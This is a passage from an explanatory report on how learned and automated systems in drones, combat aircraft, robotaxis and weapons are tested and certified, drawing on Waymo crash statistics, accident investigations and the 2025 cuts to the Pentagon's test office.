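Suppose testers want to know how eight conditions, such as altitude, sun angle and radio delay, affect how closely a drone follows its leader. Two settings for each condition give 256 combinations, but a standard design uses only 16 of them. Each condition is at its high setting in eight flights and its low setting in the other eight, and the remaining conditions are balanced between the two groups. Every flight therefore contributes to all eight comparisons. If testers changed one condition at a time, they would need 72 flights for the same precision. However, the 16 flights can't separate some combined effects, such as an effect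 of low sun that occurs only at low altitude, so testers may need extra flights to tell them apart.

In simulation, a program can use each result to choose the next condition. Suppose a drone avoids an aircraft approaching head-on but hits one coming from 90 degrees to the side. The program tries 45 degrees, then the middle of whichever half contains the change from success to failure. If there is only one such change, seven runs locate it to within 0.7 degrees. With many conditions, the program can fit an approximate model to the results and search where performance changes fastest. Testers can then try some of those borderline cases in real flights.

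The share of failures in such a search is not the failure rate in use, because the program looks for trouble. As with the extra images of fog, testers have to weight the results by how common each situation is in use. For example, suppose head-on encounters make up one in 10,000 real encounters but half of a set of 10,000 simulated ones. If 50 of the 5,000 head-on simulations end in a collision and none of the others do, the estimated rate is

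$$\frac{50}{5{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 10^{-6}$$

per encounter. With ordinary random sampling, testers would need a million simulations, on average, to see one such collision. But the estimate is only as good as the simulator and the assumed frequency of head-on encounters.

Testers can also use a few real flights to correct a large set of simulations. They take the average simulated result, $\bar{s}$, and add the average difference between real results, $r_i$, and simulations of the same $n$ flights, $s_i$:

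$$\text{estimate} = \bar{s} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - s_i)$$

Suppose a drone's distance from its assigned position varies between flights with a standard deviation of 100 metres, but the differences between the simulator's predictions and the actual distances have a standard deviation of 30 metres. With 20 flights, using the simulator reduces the standard error of the average from 22 metres to about 7. Testers would need about 220 flights to do as well without it. The flights need to be a fair sample of the simulated conditions, so testers can't simply reuse flights they chose because they were borderline. After engineers retrain the network, they also need to check whether the same correction to the simulator's predictions still applies.

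### Testing the human supervisor

If safety depends on a person stepping in, testers have to check whether the person can do so. The Department of Defense distinguishes systems in which a person approves each decision, systems that a person monitors, and systems that act alone. One vehicle may switch among all three, so testers also have to test the handovers between them.

The guidebook describes a case study by Bowers and Thomas of a drone controlled by a neural network. The drone had already been through the required airworthiness and safety reviews. Before its flight tests, a team mapped who or what controlled each function, then asked how a command could be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or applied for too long. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some handovers between human and machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre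 meant to return control safely to a person might have been unsafe.

A supervisor who over-trusts a system will accept its decisions even when they are wrong. Questionnaires can't measure this reliably, so testers need to introduce faults without warning and record what the supervisor does. The table gives invented results for three supervisors who each complete 100 simulated runs, ten with a fault.

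| Supervisor | Takes over when the system is wrong | Takes over when the system is right |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts too much | 4 of 10 | 2 of 90 |
| Trusts about the right amount | 9 of 10 | 3 of 90 |
| Trusts too little | 9 of 10 | 40 of 90 |

Even this test probably overstates how well supervisors would do in practice, because people who see a fault in every tenth run will be more alert than people who have watched a system work for months.

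Testers also measure how long a takeover takes. They should time it from when the fault begins until the vehicle is safe, because a supervisor may need several seconds to notice the fault. In the earlier example of a camera that marks the wrong parallel runway, the aircraft was 30 metres up and about ten seconds from touchdown. If the pilot needs four seconds to notice and two more to take control, the aircraft will have descended about 20 metres by then, and it will sink further before it starts to climb.

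The average takeover time can be misleading, because the slowest responses cause the accidents. To be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of takeovers are fast enough, testers need 59 successes in a row. Those trials should involve many supervisors, since one supervisor who repeats the exercise 59 times will learn to expect the fault.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force is now testing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, that will accompany crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) describes the YFQ-44A as semi-autonomous, but that term doesn't specify how much of its software was trained on data.

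These aircraft have no safety pilot on board. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. On 21 May, the company announced that flights had resumed after safety reviews and software changes. The crash isn't specific evidence against learned components, because conventional software can make the same kind of error.

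Also in April, Air Force operators took control of a YFQ-44A without engineers or test pilots for the first time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*. In July, operators flew both types in an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. MeriTalk reports that the Air Force's operational testers observed the exercise under a new rapid process that lets them collect data for fielding decisions much earlier than usual.

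The Air Force awarded production contracts in June, according to D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*. That was less than ten months after the first flight and about a month before the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target. People retained oversight of the weapon's release. A YFQ-42A later fired one from its internal bay, also at a digital target, according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. Firing at a digital target can show that the missile leaves the aircraft safely and that the chain of commands works, but not that the missile would hit a real aircraft that was jamming its radar.

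The trials have also become more complex. In October, the Air Force controlled a YFQ-44A from an F-22 in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). By November, the drones had flown in formation and practised longer-range combat tactics (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

In early December, two aircraft of each type flew to Florida for their first large exercise with crewed fighters. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes an officer who hoped the exercise would build trust in the drones as well as answer technical questions such as "does the radio work properly?" Building trust is a risky goal for a trial unless testers also measure whether the drones' performance justifies it.

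### How much a few dozen flights can support

The X-62A made 21 flights without the safety pilot having to take over. If these had been independent trials of one unchanged system, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that a takeover would be needed on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights. Because the software changed, the flights support a weaker conclusion than that. Similarly, 14 successes at 14 test points are compatible, at the same confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent.

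A few dozen flights can show more than that the technology is feasible. They can expose serious faults, as the YFQ-42A crash did, and large errors in a simulator. They can also establish that one controller is much better than another. If two controllers were equally good, a particular one would have only about a 2 per cent chance of winning at least 21 of 30 independent engagements. That result would apply only to the conditions and opponents in the trial, and the better controller could still be unsafe.

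The Department of Defense suggests certifying autonomous systems one task at a time, much as air forces qualify pilots. Testers can learn more from a small number of flights this way, because they can concentrate on a narrow set of conditions. Twenty-nine successes in a row would support a failure rate below one in ten for a single task. That result could justify a harder trial over an empty range, but not routine flights beside crewed aircraft.

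The Air Force wants at least 500 of these drones by 2032. If each flew 100 times a year and one flight in 1,000 ended in a crash, the fleet would lose 50 aircraft a year. Testers would need about 3,000 flights without a crash to show that the crash rate was below one in 1,000. A fleet of 500 could complete those flights if each aircraft flew six times, but the aircraft would already be in service by then.

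## Evidence from service records and accident investigations

A fleet in service accumulates operating hours much faster than any trial, and investigators examine its accidents. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the largest publicly available service record for a system built on learned components. Its cars use neural networks to recognise other road users and predict their movements.

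Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares how many crashes they had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Crashes with | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
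|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo shows its 95 per cent confidence intervals only in charts, but the interval for serious crashes is easy to estimate. Three crashes are compatible with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance, so if the human figure is right, the reduction is between about 85 and 99 per cent. The human figure comes from billions of miles of driving, so chance has little effect on it, but a mistake in how researchers calculated it could matter a lot.

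### How researchers built the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers build their human benchmarks from police-reported crashes and mileage from state records. They include only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates, then give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers the first 56.7 million rider-only miles.

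Human-driver benchmarks for robotaxis count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi's record with the one-in-200-mile figure would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous as it is.

Human drivers also fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate, presumably by dividing it by 0.68. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82, so the main result doesn't depend on it.

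*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used a different method. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They concluded that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of them, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no driver. Those 64 crashes, over about 50 million miles, put Waymo's crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers, with a 95 per cent interval from 60 to 75 per cent. The analysis was independent, but the mileage and the crash descriptions came from Waymo.

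The two benchmarks differ most in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before correcting for unreported crashes. The IIHS benchmark, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. In Phoenix, both are about 1.33. The San Francisco gap is probably there because Waymo gives extra weight to the dense streets its cars use most, while the IIHS researchers covered the whole urban area. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, and the IIHS figures, which cover an earlier period, imply 76 per cent fewer. Both are large reductions, but the percentage for a city depends heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison.

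### Fatal crashes

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles of driving, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that this is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while American drivers average about 80 million miles per death. With only two crashes, however, the true rate could be anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million.

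Raifman's comparison also mixes units, because it sets deaths per mile against vehicles involved in fatal crashes. The figures from Teoh and colleagues allow a fairer comparison. On the streets they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, and Waymo was involved in two. The IIHS researchers found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but average human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

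In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that a clear comparison of death rates would take about 2 billion miles of driving.

### What critics say about the record

Koopman also objects that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their mileage in California, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. This affects the injury figures. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved empty Waymo cars, and 81 per cent of those caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of crashes with people on board. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by as much as injury crashes.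 That is a good answer to the claim that empty seats explain most of the reduction.

Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on slower urban streets. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, but this may not be enough to make the comparison with human drivers fair. Almost half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. Nobody has mileage by speed limit, so researchers can't correct for the difference.

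Remote staff, who advise the cars in confusing situations, are harder to account for. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that a safety claim is incomplete without details of their help. Waymo cites an outside audit that found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. An audit doesn't measure how many crashes the staff prevented, so the record is evidence about the cars and staff together, not about the neural networks alone.

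The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Insurance claims allow a slightly harder comparison, with recent vehicles that have modern driver aids. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent lower than for these recent ones.

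Waymo's comparison misses some harm because it counts only crashes in which something hits the company's vehicle, as police data do for human drivers, and only those on surface streets. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The comparison excludes this crash because it happened on a freeway and nothing hit the Waymo.

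Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes this crash and 77 others that caused an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most of the mistakes the reviewers attributed to Waymo involved stopping in a bad place or for too long, and stopping isn't a safe fallback on a freeway.

### New cities and new software

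Waymo's injury-crash rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. This is encouraging for expansion, but the five areas share conditions that the next may lack. For example, none gets much snow, so the 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in it. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations or to other companies.

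Early results from a new city also rest on very few miles. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers, based on only two crashes. After 21 million miles there, Waymo reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes. According to Waymo, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), it had no serious crashes in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over the same mileage. A driver with that average would still have about a 30 per cent chance of having none.

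Waymo's record in other cities can still serve as prior evidence in a Bayesian analysis. The company would have to argue that the roads, weather and driving habits there are similar enough to those in the new city, and test how its system handles the differences before carrying passengers.

New software raises the same difficulty in every city at once. Waymo combines the results from all versions of its software, because dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. How long it would then take to gather enough evidence depends on the kind of crash. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week. In that distance they now have about three injury crashes, and average human drivers would have about 15. Waymo could therefore detect within a week or two that a release had made the cars as dangerous as human drivers,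 although people would already have been hurt. Based on the human rate of fatal crashes in the IIHS study, Waymo would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that a new version was no worse than human drivers. That would take eight months, probably longer than any version stays in use. For the rarest harms, Waymo therefore has to rely on the tests it says it runs on each release before deployment.

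A good average can also hide a specific weakness. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Six months later it recalled almost 4,000 more after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.

Cars that share software can also fail together. Many Waymos stopped at junctions across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The usual confidence intervals assume that crashes happen independently, so they don't allow for a single failure that causes several crashes.

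### Patriot missiles, 2003: no learned component

Investigators can find causes that crash rates don't reveal. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado on its way back to Kuwait and killed both crew members. Patriot's software, which followed written rules, compared the descending Tornado's speed and path with those of known threats and classified it as a missile that homes in on radars.

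The British board of inquiry found those rules too broad for the weapons Iraq actually had. The battery also tried to identify the aircraft by radio signal but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery lacked its full communications, so its crew had little outside information. They had about a minute to decide, and had been trained mainly to recognise general threats, not false alarms.

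Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the fighter as a ballistic missile.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system worked largely automatically and that operators were trained to trust it. This suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a month. An operational test with that mix of missiles and aircraft would have been the right place to find the problem. Exercises had already shown that the identification equipment performed poorly, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

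### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: no learned component

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Both accidents involved MCAS, conventional software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time. When that sensor gave a false reading, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

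Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds and increased how far it could move the tail in one step from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Its engineers rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because they assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. This rating made it easier to accept a single sensor.

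Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), its engineers simulated only the movement of the tail, not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the accidents, the false reading also made the control column vibrate and triggered several conflicting warnings. A simulation that started with a broken sensor and used ordinary airline crews would have been a much better test.

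Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including the assumption about pilots, the single sensor, the lack of information about MCAS in the manuals, and a badly calibrated replacement sensor. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS for the second. The NTSB and its French counterpart agreed that MCAS had played a central part but objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's actions.

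### The Uber test car, 2018: a learned component

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety operator behind the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's perception software included learned components. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
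| 5.6 | The car detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Her classification changed several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It recognised that she was in the car's path, and a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

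Uber's engineers could have planned for the unstable classification. But each time the label changed, conventional code discarded the object's previous positions, so the software couldn't determine that Herzberg was moving across the road. The software also didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Engineers had added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms, and they expected the operator to act during it.

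The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when it first detected the pedestrian. Hard braking could have stopped it in roughly 28 metres, and 2.6 seconds before impact it was still about 50 metres from her. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, immediate hard braking would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to about 17. A test-track trial with a dummy crossing in the dark, away from a crosswalk, could have exposed the fault.

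The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which was independent of Uber's software and might have prevented the death. Uber switched it off when its own software was driving, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. In simulations for the investigation, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 runs.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's inadequate oversight. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

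### The school in Minab, 2026: cause unsettled

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab. The strike killed about 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a November 2026 article in *Newsweek*. US forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting software, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. It isn't publicly known whether a learned component contributed to the choice of this target.

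The US military began investigating the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved in it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon hadn't published them by 26 November.

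Officials have meanwhile blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to press reports summarised by *Newsweek*. Iranian state media have relayed similar accounts. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cites officials involved in the investigation as saying that the US knew within hours that its forces were responsible. PressTV has an obvious interest in the story, and none of these accounts can replace the investigators' evidence.

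Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, a September 2026 article in *Outlook India*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played and said that a human makes the final decision.

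If an old record described the school as a military building, even a more accurate AI model might have repeated the mistake. Testers would then need to find out how the software performed, how the records were updated, and how long an officer had to check each target.

### What the three completed investigations share

In the Patriot, 737 MAX and Uber cases, designers relied on people to correct the system's mistakes but had little evidence that people could do so with the warnings and time available. The Patriot crew had a minute and almost no independent information, the airline pilots faced several alarms at once, and the Uber operator got her only alarm a fifth of a second before the impact.

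The dangerous combinations of faults and software design also went untested. Software can manage a false sensor reading by comparing it with another sensor, and a wavering classification by remembering where the object has been. These cases suggest that a certifier who examined only the neural network would miss much of what causes accidents. They don't show that machine learning is more dangerous than conventional software, because two of the three systems had no learned components.

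### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators study failures, so their reports rarely include how often similar systems work. The Defense Science Board task force estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft in 2003. Two shootdowns could therefore reflect a very low error rate per observation, though they were unacceptable to the pilots who had to fly there.

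Successful recoveries are especially easy to miss. On the night before the Indonesian crash, a different crew encountered the same fault on the same aircraft. An extra pilot in the cockpit helped them work out how to switch off the tail's electric motor, and they landed safely. Their written report left out much of what had happened, so the next crew took off without a proper warning.

Knowing the number of flights makes it possible to forecast accidents, but a forecast does not guarantee a good decision. After the first MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. If 4,800 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 45 years, the rate would be one fatal crash per 43 million flight hours, more than 20 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked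 on the software, and the second crash happened about three months after the estimate.

Even a large collection of crash reports can mislead if the mileage is unknown. In the IIHS study, front-to-rear collisions made up 30 per cent of Waymo's crashes and 31 per cent of human drivers' crashes, but Waymo had 70 per cent fewer of these collisions per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to the US regulator, and acknowledges that this comparison does not measure crash rates.

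US companies must report crashes but not mileage. Tesla removes most of the useful detail from its published crash reports. Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but China publishes no crash data. Waymo is the only large operator that publishes enough crash and mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate, and according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it provides its mileage voluntarily.

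## Who tests: independence, expertise and legal authority

Most certification regimes assign part of the testing or checking to people who didn't build the product and won't profit from its approval. Waymo's mileage data, by contrast, comes from the developer, which publishes it by choice.

Testers should be independent of developers, partly because developers can't easily see their own mistakes. An engineer who believes that three pixels is a safe tolerance will write both the requirement and the test around that figure. Test results also need interpretation. Suppose a contract requires 85 per cent hits, and a team fires 30 missiles, of which six miss. The missile fails with 80 per cent. If the developer persuades the testers to discard three of the misses because of gusts of wind, the score becomes 24 out of 27, or 89 per cent, and the missile passes. The developer may be right about the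 wind, but someone with no stake in the result should decide whether to discard those shots.

Developers have more grounds to dispute a failed test when the component is learned. If a network misreads an image, its developer can say that the label was wrong or that the scene was outside the operational domain. Testers therefore need to settle whether each label is correct and each scene is within the domain before they run the network.

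Buyers have a conflict of interest too. A military programme manager has to keep to a budget and a schedule, and a bad test result threatens both.

### Three ways to separate the tester

Congress created the Pentagon test office in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed in tests. The Senate voted for it by 91 to 5, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The armed services run the tests through their own test organisations, under plans that the office approves for major programmes, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office's director can speak to the defence secretary without anyone else's permission, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises US laws. But the director can't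 veto a weapon, and officials can go ahead despite an unfavourable report, as they did with the P-8A.

Civil aviation has less separation between manufacturers and the people who approve their designs. The FAA lets large manufacturers set up units of their own employees who approve parts of a design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft far better than a visiting official could, and the FAA has far too few engineers to replace them. But they also depend on the manufacturer for their salaries and promotions. A House committee investigating the 737 MAX found that 39 per cent of such employees in a 2016 Boeing survey had perceived undue pressure.

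Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020. The FAA now has to check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on a critical design feature, and managers who interfere with the employees responsible for approvals face penalties. A neural network that detects the runway and guides the autopilot in fog would almost certainly count as critical, but a system that only suggests a cruising altitude probably wouldn't.

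Private assessment bodies are common in other industries. In Europe, for example, companies called notified bodies certify many medical devices, and each manufacturer chooses and pays its own assessor. One notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of the French firm PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the products. An assessor who reads a developer's training records but never runs the network on new images could be deceived in much the same way.

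An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some factories to have randomly assigned pollution auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose work was subject to repeat checks. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than auditors hired by the factories themselves to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit.

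| | Pentagon test office | Delegated approval | Private assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs most tests | The armed services | The manufacturer | The developer |
| Who checks them | Defence officials outside the services | The manufacturer's employees, supervised by the regulator | Another company |
| Who pays the checkers | The government | The manufacturer | Usually the developer |
| Effect of a bad finding | The secretary and Congress hear about it | The approval stops until the fault is fixed | The developer gets no certificate, but may try another assessor |

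The Pentagon's arrangement is the most independent of the three, but it depends on the defence secretary to staff the office.

### The cut to 30 posts

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and to drop every function that was redundant or not required by law (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, audits what followed. Military Times (2026) and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* give further figures from the audit.

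Counts of the civilian staff before the order range from 82 to 126, largely because they measure different things.

| Source | Civilians before | What the figure counts | Reduction to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Times | 126 | Authorised posts | 76% |
| CBS News | 118 | Civilian employees | 75% |
| Breaking Defense | 106 | Authorised posts that were filled | 72% |
| GAO | 89 | Authorised posts in the units its appendix lists | 66% |
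| DefenseScoop | 82 | Civilians, according to a defence official | 63% |

The fairest comparison is between 126 and 30, since both count authorised posts. GAO's appendix probably adds up to only 89 because it omits units that the reorganisation abolished. Some reports, including Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), instead start from 94 people, which is the official's 82 civilians plus 12 military staff. On that basis, the office shrank by about half. The gap between 106 and 82 may reflect people who were already leaving.

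The order also ended contractor support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) put the number of contract staff at 100 to 200, so the office may have lost more contractors than civilian staff.

By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 authorised civilian posts, but they were unevenly spread. The cyber unit had nine of its original ten posts. The land warfare unit, which would presumably oversee the Army's tank-hunting missile, had fallen from 19 to four and then risen to five.

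The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, counts a fall from 251 to 152, presumably from lists issued on different dates. Not all of the fall was due to the cuts. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. According to an earlier letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the programmes it dropped included the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, a planned replacement for some Black Hawk helicopters. Even with the shorter list, the workload rose from about two programmes per authorised post to almost four.

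Coverage is thinnest on the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast track that skips many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. The law doesn't explicitly require it to oversee them, but according to PolicyRisk's summary, the director can designate more programmes as major. If so, the office could cover more of the fast track under existing law, provided it had enough staff. Office staff told GAO they feared the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

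### Speed against a second opinion

Hegseth argued that the office duplicated others' work and slowed the delivery of weapons. He put the saving at $300 million a year, out of a budget that CBS News gives as roughly $377 million. Most of that must come from contracts and other spending, because even if each of the 96 abolished civilian posts cost $250,000 a year, they would account for only $24 million.

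In November 2025 he extended the argument to the whole weapons-buying system, as Military Times reports: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The delays he complains about are real. GAO reported in 2025 that major programmes were expected to take about 12 years, on average, to deliver their first usable capability. But GAO blames many of the delays on unrealistic plans whose flaws are found in testing, and cutting oversight won't make those plans more realistic.

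Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. That is plausible for a conventional weapon, since separate boards still review its explosives and airworthiness. It is less convincing for a network that chooses targets, because attacking a tractor instead of a tank would both fail the mission and endanger civilians, and the fuze board wouldn't catch that error.

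Critics also question the motive for the order. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said that the office's plan to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile-defence project had helped to trigger it. Anonymous accounts are weak evidence of motive, and the lack of a published justification is a stronger complaint. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis supporting the cuts. By May it had also missed a legal deadline for reporting their effects.

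GAO acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff said that they had been given more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". GAO doesn't identify any weapon that has reached troops this way, but this is only mildly reassuring because an office with fewer people will also find fewer shortfalls.

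### The January 2026 AI strategy

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 applies the same preference for speed to software. It sets a target of deploying new AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also sets up a board that can waive testing and other requirements unless a statute imposes them.

Because of that exception, the board can't waive the operational testing that the law requires for major weapons. But most of the rules specific to AI are department policy, which the exception doesn't protect. They include Directive 3000.09 and the test office's own manual, with its independent test set. A new language model for a headquarters isn't a major weapon programme, so it could go into use without any test that the law prescribes.

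Thirty days is enough time to gather some kinds of evidence. By the failure-free formula, testers need about 3,000 independent cases without an error to show that a model's error rate is below one in 1,000. Running 100 cases a day is feasible if the model extracts dates from documents and a program can check the answers, but not if each case is a field exercise with troops. Testers could build the test cases before the release and keep them secret, but somebody would still have to study how officers use the new model, and a month leaves little time for that.

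### Congress's response

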